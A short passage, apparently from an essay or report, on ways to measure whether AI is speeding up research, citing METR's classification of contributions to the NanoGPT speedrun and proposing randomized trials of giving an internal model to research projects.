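Tracing individual advances would give evidence closer to that outcome. METR's staff have classified the contributions of people and AI agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They have also examined records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that they are coming faster. An AI company could go further by randomly choosing which research projects get its best internal model, then comparing how much each project improves the next model for the same computing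 budget.
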